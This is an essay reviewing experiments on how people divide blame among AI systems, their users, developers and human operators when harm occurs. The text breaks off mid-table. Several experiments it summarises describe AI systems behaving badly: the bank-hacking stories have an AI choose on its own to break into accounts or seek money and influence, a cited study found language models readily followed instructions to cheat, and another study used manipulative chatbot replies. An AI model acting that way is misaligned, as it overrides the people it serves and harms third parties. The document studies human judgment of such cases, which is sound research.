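People could have a stronger motive to use an AI as a scapegoat when they would otherwise blame themselves. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues tested this in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024). Participants judged from photographs whether mushrooms were edible, with help from an AI app. They then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a mushroom to a friend, who became ill. In the second of two experiments, 501 people rated their own blame at 4.74 out of 7, the AI's at 4.63, the developers' at 4.27 and the friend's at 3.70.

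Blame for the AI had almost no correlation with self-blame (0.01), so participants who blamed the app more did not tend to blame themselves less. It correlated strongly with blame for the developers (0.63). A habit of choosing high numbers can't easily explain this, because it would have raised self-blame too. Many participants may have thought of the app and its developers as one target. However, these correlations only compare different people. Someone who is generally severe about technology might blame both the app and its developers heavily, yet blame the developers somewhat less if the app seemed to have a mind. Only an experiment that varies how much the app seems to have a mind could detect that effect.

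Perceived mind hardly predicted blame for the app either. The correlation was 0.01 for having a mind of its own, 0.02 for free will and 0.09 for intention. Mara and colleagues describe an indirect link, in which people who saw more mind in the app considered it more responsible for its actions, and those who considered it more responsible blamed it more. But both of those correlations were moderate, so they do not guarantee that perceived mind itself correlates with blame.

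Research on brands suggests that a company could be worse off if its algorithm seems to have a mind. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, report eight experiments on how consumers respond when a company's mistake causes harm. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a human had, possibly because an algorithm seems to have less agency and therefore less responsibility for the harm. If so, companies benefit when an algorithm seems mindless, and giving it a human name should make the public's reaction worse. A scapegoat would have the opposite effect, protecting the company more the more responsible it seemed. However, an attitude to a brand is not the same as blame, and replacing an employee with an algorithm changes more than apparent agency.

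### Why experience sometimes matters more than agency

The path model of blame, in which people consider what an agent intended and could have prevented, gives agency the central role. Yet in Joo's first study, experience was the stronger predictor of the AI's share. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found something similar in the two experiments where Lucy was the victim. In a mediation analysis, the intentional version raised blame for George partly through higher perceived experience, and not through agency at all. (The effect through experience in the second experiment appears as 0.70, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.15, so one of these numbers must be a misprint.)

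The choice of questions may explain much of this. The agency items covered George's ability to remember things, recognise someone, reason and communicate, but not planning or self-control, which matter more for blame. Every participant had also read that George recognises faces and takes commands, so even in the accident that killed Lucy, his agency rating averaged 4.76 out of 7. His experience rating averaged only 1.82 in that case, so it had more room to rise. The experience items also included getting angry, which is easy to infer about a robot that attacks a colleague.

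In the version where George killed Lucy intentionally, participants also read that it was "unclear whether George feels remorse", which hinted at feelings. The accident version did not include this line. The line cannot be the whole explanation, because perceived experience played the same role in the second experiment, which left it out. But neither experiment manipulated perceived experience by itself.

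In the third experiment, when the victim was a company, George's intention did not significantly raise either dimension of perceived mind, but blame for him still rose from 2.37 to 3.57. People can evidently blame a robot more for intentional harm without seeing more of a mind in it.

The two dimensions can work in opposite directions, as the money game in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* showed. In each of ten rounds, the participant and a partner each chose either "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner". Both lost money if both chose "I want more", and neither gained anything if both gave way. The robot chose "I want more" in six rounds, in random order, whatever the participant did. Participants had been falsely told that people earn 500 yen on average, and they all earned less.

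Among the 48 participants, the robot's responsibility score fell as perceived agency increased (a correlation of -0.43) and rose with perceived experience (0.34). The researchers suggest that a robot with a good memory and the ability to plan seemed unlikely to have played badly, so people looked for the mistake in their own choices, whereas a robot with feelings might have been selfish. Neither correlation was significant when the partner was a computer.

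This responsibility score was the robot's rating minus the participant's own, so a lower score could mean that people blamed the robot less or blamed themselves more. A fixed-sum allocation has the same weakness. The result also depends on uncertainty about who was at fault. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) linked perceived agency to more blame when the failure was the robot's own.

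### Why a more humanlike car gets less blame

The best-known evidence that seeming to have a mind can reduce the blame a machine gets comes from a driving simulator experiment. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine*, had 100 people drive an ordinary car, a car that could steer and control its own speed, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded voice. Near the end, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a practically unavoidable crash. People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but they blamed Iris 0.44 standard deviations less than the self-driving car without a name or voice.

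The blame score combined the car, the people who designed it and the company behind it. It included questions about whether the car should be destroyed and whether the engineer and the company deserved punishment. Slate (2014) reported that people assigned less blame and punishment to all three when the car was humanized. This doesn't resemble scapegoating, since humanizing the car seems to have reduced blame for its makers too. But the published analysis uses only the combined score, so it can't show how much the blame fell for each.

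Waytz and colleagues attribute the result to Iris's perceived competence. If another driver hits someone whose driving we trust, we readily accept that the other driver was at fault. People trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car and thought she was smarter and better at anticipating events. They did not like her significantly more, so affection is an unlikely explanation.

People also judge a self-driving car's choice of whom to harm more favorably when the car is humanized. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), a vehicle had to sacrifice either the person inside or one or more pedestrians. People judged each choice more morally justifiable when a human driver made it than when a self-driving car did. The gap shrank, but did not close, when the car was called Alina and described as having thoughts. Young and Monroe had found a similar effect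 with mentalistic descriptions. Mayer and colleagues measured how justifiable the choice was rather than how much blame the car deserved, but in the path model a good justification lowers blame.

### Good reasons and bad intentions

The apparent conflict with Joo's results may come from differences in the events. Iris was hit by another driver and Alina faced a choice between two deaths, whereas Joo's AIs plainly did something wrong. Perhaps when a machine seems to have a mind, people can interpret its actions as they would a person's, crediting it with good reasons for a defensible act or suspecting bad intent behind a transgression.

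Malle's mine experiments support the first half, since people blamed a robot less for failing to sacrifice one person when they read that it had struggled with the decision. The money game fits the second half if people took a robot with feelings to be greedy. Shank and DeSanti's participants also saw more intention in an AI when they saw more mind in it, but this is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

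But bad intent cannot explain every increase in blame. Dawtry and Callan found that people blamed robots more when they saw more agency in them, even in accidents where nothing suggested that the robot meant harm. A mind also implies an ability to notice and avoid danger, so the hypothesis must allow that seeing a mind can also raise blame by making a harm seem preventable. Iris's crash was not preventable, so her apparent intelligence gave people no reason to think she should have done better.

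Joo's second study is harder to explain. Mentioning Tay's dog and favourite film was enough to raise the AI's fault rating, though these details suggest neither a bad motive nor any skill at ranking patients. Participants did not say what they thought Tay had intended. They may have blamed it because it seemed like a person, without working out a motive.

Perceived competence could instead explain the whole pattern. Iris's voice made people trust the car more, while Tay's biography had no detectable effect on trust. Perhaps people blame a humanlike machine less only if its human features also make it seem good at its job, and the reasons they imagine for its choices matter little.

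No study has tested these explanations against each other. An experiment could describe the same AI with or without a thoughtful inner life, keep its apparent skill constant, and have it make either a defensible choice or a plainly wrong one. If the reasons people imagine behind a choice affect blame, describing an inner life should reduce blame for the defensible choice and increase it for the wrong one. If only apparent skill reduces blame, describing an inner life should not reduce it for either choice. Separate blame ratings for the AI, its developer and the company would also show whether any blame had moved between them.

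## How is blame divided among the AI, its user and its developer?

Who gets the blame could depend more on what the AI chose to do, and what people told it to do, than on how much of a mind it seems to have. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI that hacks into hundreds of bank accounts, causing losses of millions of dollars. Participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated how much each party caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them, and how likely the losses would have been without it.

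### Who chose the crime

The first experiment gave 50 participants a scenario in which a man called Henry asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack a bank. Participants blamed the AI (78) much more than Henry (45). The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied the AI's autonomy, meaning its freedom to choose goals and how to reach them.

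| AI autonomy | What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Henry tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Middle | Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 74 | 50 |
| High | Henry mentions that he needs money for political projects, and the AI decides for itself to seek money and influence | 73 | 49 |

Raising the AI's autonomy from low to middle reversed the order of blame, but raising it from middle to high changed almost nothing. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the difference between the AI's blame ratings at middle and high autonomy has a margin of error of about 11 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest effect of the second increase, but not one as large as the effect of the first.

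The first step changes Henry as well as the AI. In the low-autonomy version he is "a malicious user" who orders a crime, while in the middle version he makes a careless request. The last step gives the AI a goal of its own, but in both the middle and last versions the AI chooses to hack and Henry does not intend a crime. The simplest reading is that people put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime, rather than blaming an AI steadily more as its autonomy grows.

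Henry's rating of 49 in the high-autonomy version is surprising, since he didn't ask the AI to do anything. In the story, his conversation with the AI triggered its pursuit of power, and some readers may have blamed him for that. Others may have been reluctant to give a zero to someone they had been asked to rate.

### Closeness, norms, foresight and what would have happened otherwise

Psychologists have identified several principles that people use to pick out the main cause of a harm. People tend to see later events in a chain as more causal than earlier ones, and they look for whoever violated a norm. They also consider whether someone could have predicted the harm and whether it would have happened without that person.

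In the middle version, the first three principles all point to the AI. It carried out the theft and broke the law, and participants thought it could foresee the losses better than Henry could (69 versus 42). The result therefore cannot show which principle mattered most. In the first experiment, 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to norm violations.

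The low-autonomy version is more informative because Henry gets most of the blame even though the AI still carries out the theft. In an earlier experiment that Carro and Lagnado cite, one human instigated a wrong and another carried it out, and people generally saw the second as the main cause. Participants may have assumed that an AI following a direct order could not refuse, as a human accomplice can, and treated it as a mechanism for carrying out Henry's choice. An AI that picks the method itself weakens the link between his request and the theft.

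Some mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues reasoned similarly about the company that deployed an AI. One assigned an AI 20% of the fault for repeating confidential information, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Others treated the AI as more independent of its deployer.

The counterfactual principle predicted blame poorly. In the low-autonomy version, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without Henry and without the AI, yet they blamed Henry about 40 points more. A later experiment added the AI's developer to this version. Participants then rated the likelihood of the losses without Henry at 59, up from about 24, but blamed him just as much. The chance that a robbery would have happened anyway seems to do little to reduce blame for the person who ordered it.

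### Swapping the human and the AI

The third experiment reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank. The 160 participants read either that the AI told him to break into the accounts or that it told him only to make money quickly. Together with the results of the second experiment, their answers show how much blame a human and an AI each received for the same part in the crime.

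| Part in the crime | Blame if a human did it | Blame if the AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role, by 20 to 40 points. The gap was widest for carrying out an order, which fits the idea that people expect a human to refuse. But the stories in which the AI gave the order were also stranger, because the AI wanted money for its own political campaign and was called "rogue" in one version. Participants may have found it especially hard to excuse a person who robbed a bank on such instructions.

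The swap also helps to explain why studies disagree about whether people blame AI more or less than humans. The result can depend on whether a study compares the AI with another party to the same event or with a human in the same position. An AI that chose to hack got more blame than the man who had asked it for money (74 against 50), but less than a man who made the same choice (94).

### What happens when the developer enters the story

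The fourth experiment described what the AI's developer had done. In the low-autonomy version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the middle version, the developer had not done enough security testing. The fifth experiment left the developer out and described the AI as two parts: a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Each experiment had about 160 participants.

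| Version of the story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| The same, with a developer who knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The same, with the AI in two parts | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | not mentioned |
| Henry asks only for money | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| The same, with a developer who tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| The same, with the AI in two parts | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | not mentioned |

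When Henry had asked only for money, participants blamed the developer even more than the AI that committed the theft. Blaming the AI evidently did not stop them from blaming the developer too. The AI was closer to the outcome, which would predict more blame for the AI, but the developer had broken a norm by skimping on tests, and participants thought it could foresee the losses about as well as the AI could (62 for the developer and 61 for the AI).

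Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer lowers people's ratings of the user but not of the AI, but the evidence is limited. Blame for the user, Henry, fell only when he had asked just for money, from 50 to 36 (p = 0.044). The AI's rating also fell by about 5 points, which could be due to chance. A direct test found no significant difference between the two drops, so the experiment does not establish that adding a developer reduces blame for the user more than for the AI.

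The stories also differed in other ways. The version with the developer said that Henry went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That should have raised blame for him, so adding the developer could have lowered his blame by more than the fall suggests. But this version also left out his plan to spend the money on a political campaign, which the second experiment had mentioned. The first experiment's story is a closer comparison because it had no campaign either. Henry's rating fell from 45 in that experiment to 36 in the version with the developer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

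The evidence that splitting the AI in two reduces blame for Henry is stronger. His rating of 28 is well below both 50 and 45, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The story added no new person, so people can blame a user less without finding another human to blame. One explanation Carro and Lagnado consider is that people hold each contributor less responsible when several contributions each seem enough to produce a harm.

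Splitting the AI into two parts did not reduce the blame it received. Blame ratings for the two parts averaged about 75, compared with 74 for the undivided system. Carro and Lagnado report that the split lowered the AI's causality rating from 79.5 to 68.7. They say the lower figure averages the two parts, but it is the rating of the language model alone. The average is 73.5, so the rating fell about half as much as they report.

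When the AI had chosen the crime, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 versus 70). The tool was closer to the theft, so closeness seems to affect how people divide blame between two parts of a machine, as it does between two humans. When Henry had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the two parts about equally.

In these experiments, blame was easiest to change for a user who had done little wrong. Henry's blame rating stayed between 87 and 93 when he ordered the crime, whatever else the story contained, but ranged from 28 to 50 when he only asked for money. People may blame a user like the second Henry moderately when the story contains few other explanations for the harm, and less when it contains more.

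In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) similarly found that people shifted blame toward other parties as the human driver or soldier became less involved in the harm.

### How observers judge developers

A developer who knew the AI was dangerous and released it anyway got about as much blame (78) as one who tested too little to discover the danger (82). This is surprising because participants thought the first developer could foresee the losses much better (81 against 62), and knowingly taking a risk usually seems worse than carelessness. But the first developer's scenario also included a malicious user, who may have drawn blame away from the developer. An experiment comparing recklessness with carelessness would need to keep the user's behavior the same.

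Other studies disagree about whether people hold the developer or the AI more responsible. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), university students given scenarios about automation failures tended to assign more responsibility to the developer. In *Exploring How Users Attribute Responsibilities Across Different Stakeholders in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen, Tsai and Yuan, 2024), 1,173 people surveyed about video recommendations on YouTube Kids held the AI more accountable. The settings may explain the difference, because users can see the system recommend a video, whereas a story about a failure may lead people to ask who built the system badly.

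Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants manipulative chatbot replies, such as ones that agreed too eagerly or pressed for private information. Participants differed on whether companies and developers, the model itself, or users were responsible, and they often described responsibility as shared or unclear.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that when people blame an AI, their complaints can help identify the humans at fault. If people say they don't know how a system works, the designers may have failed to explain it. If they say they could not overrule it, the organisation using it may have given it too much authority. Carro and Lagnado's ratings support part of this argument, since people who blamed the AI also blamed its developer when they knew what the developer had done. In real cases, though,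 the public often doesn't know what the developer did. Killoran and Park also did not test whether particular complaints lead investigators to the right people.

### When humans and machines act independently

In the bank stories, one party instructs the other. Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that act independently and both contribute to a harm, in three studies with 628 participants. The stories were about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Blame depended on who had broken a norm, whether human or machine, whereas in the role swap people blamed the human more for the same act. A machine that acts independently cannot be excused for following orders, so people may have one less reason to be lenient toward it.

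In the third of these studies, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. Such a trade-off is evidence that blame moves between agents only if participants rated each agent separately. It also differs from an AI becoming a scapegoat because it seems to have a mind, since the same pattern appeared when the blame fell on a human.

People also seem to judge humans and machines similarly in health care. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. The therapist was either an AI or a human helpline worker, and showed high, medium or low empathy. Participants judged the therapist, the clinician who had recommended the service, and the founder who had designed the AI or trained the helpline workers.

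Blame for BeBetter and Ben did not differ significantly at any level of empathy, but each version had only about 50 readers, so the study could have missed sizeable differences. When Ben showed little empathy, participants blamed him more than the founder and the clinician. They made no such distinction among BeBetter, its founder and the clinician. Overall, they blamed the three parties more in the AI version than in the human version. Since the two therapists received similar blame, much of the extra blame probably went to the founder and the clinician.

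A company that designs an AI may seem more directly connected to what the AI says than a trainer is to what a trainee says. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives". Another insisted that BeBetter was a computer program with no human emotion and "cannot carry ANY culpability".

Foreseeability did not explain why participants blamed the two therapists similarly. At medium and low empathy, participants thought that Ben could foresee the self-harm better than BeBetter could, but they did not blame him significantly more. If they had applied the same standard to both, they should have blamed the AI less because it was less able to foresee the harm. They may instead have blamed BeBetter for failing to do what a therapist should do, whether or not it could foresee the result.

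In more ordinary situations, people often assign more responsibility to the AI than to the person working with it. *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) found this overall among 321 participants who judged decisions shared by a human and an AI. Some outcomes were good and others bad, so the result concerns responsibility in general rather than blame. The study compares two parties to one decision, as in the middle-autonomy bank story, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that people blame humans more than AIs for the same act.

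How people divide blame may also depend on culture. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) describes an experiment in which 351 people from OECD countries and 302 from India made simulated military and rescue decisions with advice from an AI or a human expert. The Indian participants held the AI, its programmer and its producer much more responsible than the OECD participants did, but the two groups considered themselves about equally responsible. The researchers recruited the groups through different online platforms, so culture may not explain the whole difference.

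### Described autonomy and perceived agency

Carro and Lagnado vary the AI's autonomy, a fact in the story about who set the goal and who chose the means. Perceived agency is the reader's impression of how well the AI can think and plan. The two often go together, but a reader might think that an AI that only follows orders is a brilliant planner, or that a robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route thinks very little. Carro and Lagnado call their three levels "agency", but they did not ask participants what mental capacities they saw in the AI.

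When Dawtry and Callan called the same equipment an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine", people saw more agency in it and blamed it more. In their mediation analyses, perceived agency accounted for about half of the extra blame, and perceived experience accounted for no detectable share. They did not test whether blame raised perceived agency instead. The word "autonomous" also describes the robot's freedom from control, so the labels do not fully separate that freedom from perceived agency.

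The manager responsible for safety got almost the same blame whether the accident involved a robot or a machine, with a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. In the military study, neither the commanding officer nor the technical operator got significantly less blame when the robot was more advanced. Greater apparent agency increased blame for the technology without clearly reducing it for the people in charge.

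These effects were much smaller than the effect of the AI choosing the crime. Changing the label raised blame by about 5% of the scale, and the more advanced abilities raised it by about 10%. In the bank story, blame for the AI was higher by more than 25% of the scale when it chose to hack than when it followed an order. The stories and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a reader's general impression of an AI's abilities appears to matter less than whether the AI chose the harmful act.

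Perceived agency may still influence how people interpret such a choice. In the mushroom-app experiments by Mara and colleagues (summarised in Ethical Psychology, 2025), how much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the poisoning and could have done so. The ability to prevent harm requires some agency, but a general rating of how well a system thinks or remembers would not measure that ability.

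Wording can change both an AI's described autonomy and its perceived agency. In the middle-autonomy bank story, the AI "took the initiative" and "figured out on its own" how to make money. These phrases describe its autonomy but also make it sound like a thinking person. According to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), describing an AI as an agent affects how much responsibility people assign to it and to its makers. Part of the effect of autonomy could therefore come from phrases that suggest the AI has a mind.

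The evidence that described autonomy affects blame, particularly the AI's choice of a harmful method, is stronger than the evidence for perceived agency. Carro and Lagnado randomly assigned the level of described autonomy and found a large effect on blame for both the AI and the user. Perceived agency probably contributes too, since people blamed robots more after reading that they had greater abilities, but no experiment here varied perceived agency while keeping the AI's described freedom and abilities the same. More apparent agency may not always bring more blame. An AI that forms its own ambition (high autonomy) would seem to have more agency than one that looks for a way to meet a request (middle autonomy), yet participants blamed the two about equally.

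## Do people who supervise or delegate to AI get too much blame or too little?

Many AI systems work alongside a person whose job is to watch for errors, approve decisions or take over in an emergency. One worry is that this person will take the blame for a system they could barely control. The opposite worry is that people who hand a task to an AI will escape blame by pointing to the machine.

The worries that people who supervise or delegate to AI get too much blame and too little can both be justified, because they involve different comparisons. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, onlookers might blame the person in the driver's seat more than the car, but less than they would blame someone who did the same in an ordinary car. The person in the seat may also feel more or less responsible than onlookers judge them to be, which would have to be measured separately.

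### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's computers normally overruled any pilot command that would cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. But ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the plane switched to a mode without that protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. To recover, the pilots needed to point the nose down.

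The plane's design made this harder to work out. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The controls also gave neither pilot a physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

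French investigators cited the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, under these rules only the pilot can have failed. Yet the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which gave them little practice for such an emergency.

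Elish acknowledges that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so the dispute is about how much of the blame they deserved. A few well-known accidents also cannot show how often operators become crumple zones. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. The technicians could not have known about the fault, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators may be most exposed to blame when they visibly made a mistake and the public hears about it before anyone has examined the system.

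### When a human and a machine share the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies to test whether people blame a human more than a machine that made the same mistake. Participants read about cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors and intervenes if necessary. Either could be a human or a machine, and every story ended with a pedestrian's death.

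In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake more, by about 60 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies, and it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. In other stories, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Here, participants in all five studies blamed the human more than the machine.

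| Study | Material | Participants judging shared control | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | Short stories | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | Dilemmas about killing one person or five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | Realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | Realistic news articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

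Study 5 repeated Study 4 with a sample that resembled the US population, and the gap between blame for the human and blame for the machine fell to a quarter of its previous size. The human's blame rating was about 69 out of 100 and the machine's about 66, so the human was hardly absorbing blame on the machine's behalf.

Machines seem to receive less blame when they share the driving with a human. In Study 1, when machines were both the primary and secondary drivers, participants rated the machine's blame at 68. That rating fell to 57 when the secondary driver was human and to 53 when the primary driver was human. Participants rated each party separately, so the question format did not force this drop.

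Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found what looks like the opposite. In two studies with 198 and 317 people, each participant read several stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. For each participant, the driver was either a human in every story or a machine in every story. Participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes, although the gap was small and, in the second study, inconclusive for simple driving situations.

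The studies probably conflict because their designs differ. In Franklin's study, each participant judged either a human or a machine driving alone, and the researchers compared the two groups. Awad's participants judged a human and a machine that had both contributed to the same death. A machine may get more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less than it would alone when a human shares the car. The drop from 68 to 57 or 53 in Awad's first study fits this account. The studies also used participants from different countries, and a single experiment with all these combinations would be a better test.

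Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. This is evidence against the explanation that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. People may instead hold machines to a higher standard, but the study did not test this.

### Do observers excuse an operator who could not have helped?

The path model of blame predicts that people will blame an operator less if the operator could not have prevented the harm. Franklin's participants followed this pattern, assigning average blame of about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple driving situations and 47 in complex ones.

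People seem less willing to make allowances for the difficulty of supervising a machine. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time. It then reached a situation it could not handle and signaled for the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

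Participants recognised that distraction had made the driver less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They held a distracted driver about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, and their estimates of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. They held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer.

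One defense of these judgments is that distracted drivers are responsible for their own lack of ability, much as drunk drivers are. This works for a driver who chose to read the news, but less well for one whose mind wandered, since long periods of monitoring make wandering likely. Participants judged the two drivers about the same. However, Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal duties and roles, so some participants may have meant that supervising the car was the driver's job, without thinking that the driver deserved much criticism.

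In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that observers assigned a human more responsibility for an AI's mistake if the system had a manual mode, which lets a person take control, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. The scenarios included autonomous cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and financial planning, according to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*.

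Arnestad and colleagues examined two explanations for how an available manual mode affects blame for the human. It may make the human seem more of a cause of the harm, and it may make it easier to imagine the human stepping in. In the bank-hacking stories by Carro and Lagnado, by contrast, people's beliefs about what would have happened without a party were poor predictors of how much they blamed that party. People may care less about whether the harm would have happened without someone than about whether they can imagine that person preventing it. For example, a steering wheel makes it easy to imagine a driver preventing a crash, even if the driver had only half a second to react.

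In the first experiment, people nevertheless preferred a car with a manual mode, even though it cost extra and the AI drove more efficiently. A buyer could therefore pay more for a feature that makes them no safer and exposes them to more blame.

People sometimes hold the occupants of automated vehicles responsible even when the occupants cannot take control. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted responsibility to the automated vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver could not override it. But *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, cites evidence that people still hold the occupants of fully automated cars somewhat responsible, partly because they expect occupants to foresee possible harm.

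### Does delegating to a machine reduce blame?

To test whether people escape blame by using a machine, we need to compare them with people who did the same thing without one. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick made this comparison using stories about vehicles and soldiers. Participants blamed the driver of an ordinary vehicle more than the user of an autonomous vehicle that caused identical harm. They also blamed a soldier who caused the harm personally more than one who delegated the duty to a robot.

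This finding is compatible with the studies of shared driving. Awad's participants compared the human with the machine, while McManus and colleagues compared a human who used a machine with one who did not. People can blame an operator more than the machine and still blame the operator less than someone who acted directly. The lower blame may also be fair, since a passenger who did not know how the car would behave has done less wrong than a careless driver.

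Delegating to another person would also put some distance between someone and the harm. But Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

Delegation can also make people more willing to do wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which participants earned more by misreporting die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five stayed honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating was less common when they had to give the machine explicit rules. When given written instructions to cheat fully, language models were much more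 likely than human agents to comply.

These experiments measured what people did, not whether anyone blamed them for it. But vague instructions of the kind that encouraged cheating also seem to reduce blame. In Carro and Lagnado's bank stories, people blamed Henry much less when he had only asked the AI for money than when he had ordered the theft. When he only asked for money, he apparently did not foresee the crime, whereas someone who sets a machine to maximise profit in a reporting task can easily guess that it will lie. Observers who treat both as careless users would blame the second too little.

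### How people judge their own part

People might blame an AI to excuse their own conduct but not accept the same excuse from others. Dong and Bocian (2023) tested this in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, which reports three studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that a Tesla hit a pedestrian after either they or someone called Alex had set it to an "Assertive" driving mode. They rated the person's conduct from -50 (very bad, or deserving a lot of blame) to 50. They rated themselves at -32.6 and Alex at -36.0, and they saw slightly more agency in the car when judging themselves.

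The difference of about 3 points is small, and it is less certain than the published test suggests because the test treats each participant's four ratings as independent. Participants also judged themselves slightly more favourably when the car avoided an accident, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to judge oneself favourably.

The second study gives clearer evidence. Its 587 participants judged a person who had $10 to share with a stranger. That person was either the participant or someone called Riley, and in the selfish version they kept $8. An AI advisor called Delphi had said beforehand that such a split was either ethical or unethical.

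| What Delphi said about keeping $8 | Rating of oneself | Rating of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | -11.6 | -20.8 |
| Unethical | -18.2 | -12.9 |

Participants were more lenient toward themselves than toward Riley only when the AI had approved the selfish choice. When it had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly. This suggests, as Dong and Bocian conclude, that the advice served as an excuse. But the study had no human advisor for comparison, so a friend's approval might have worked just as well.

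The third study extended the result to people of the participant's own gender. When Delphi had approved the selfish split, participants rated a person of their own gender at -0.5 and a person of another gender at -7.6. Without an AI in the story, the ratings were -9.9 and -8.6. The AI's approval made a difference, but again the study doesn't show that the approval had to come from an AI.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared AI partners with human partners in four studies with 1,801 participants. In most of the studies, a two-member team at a bank handled loan applications, and an audit found the team responsible for discrimination or irresponsible lending but did not identify which member had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100. In the fourth study,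 some participants imagined being a member of the team and others judged an employee.

| Whose share of responsibility | Partner is an AI | Partner is a human |
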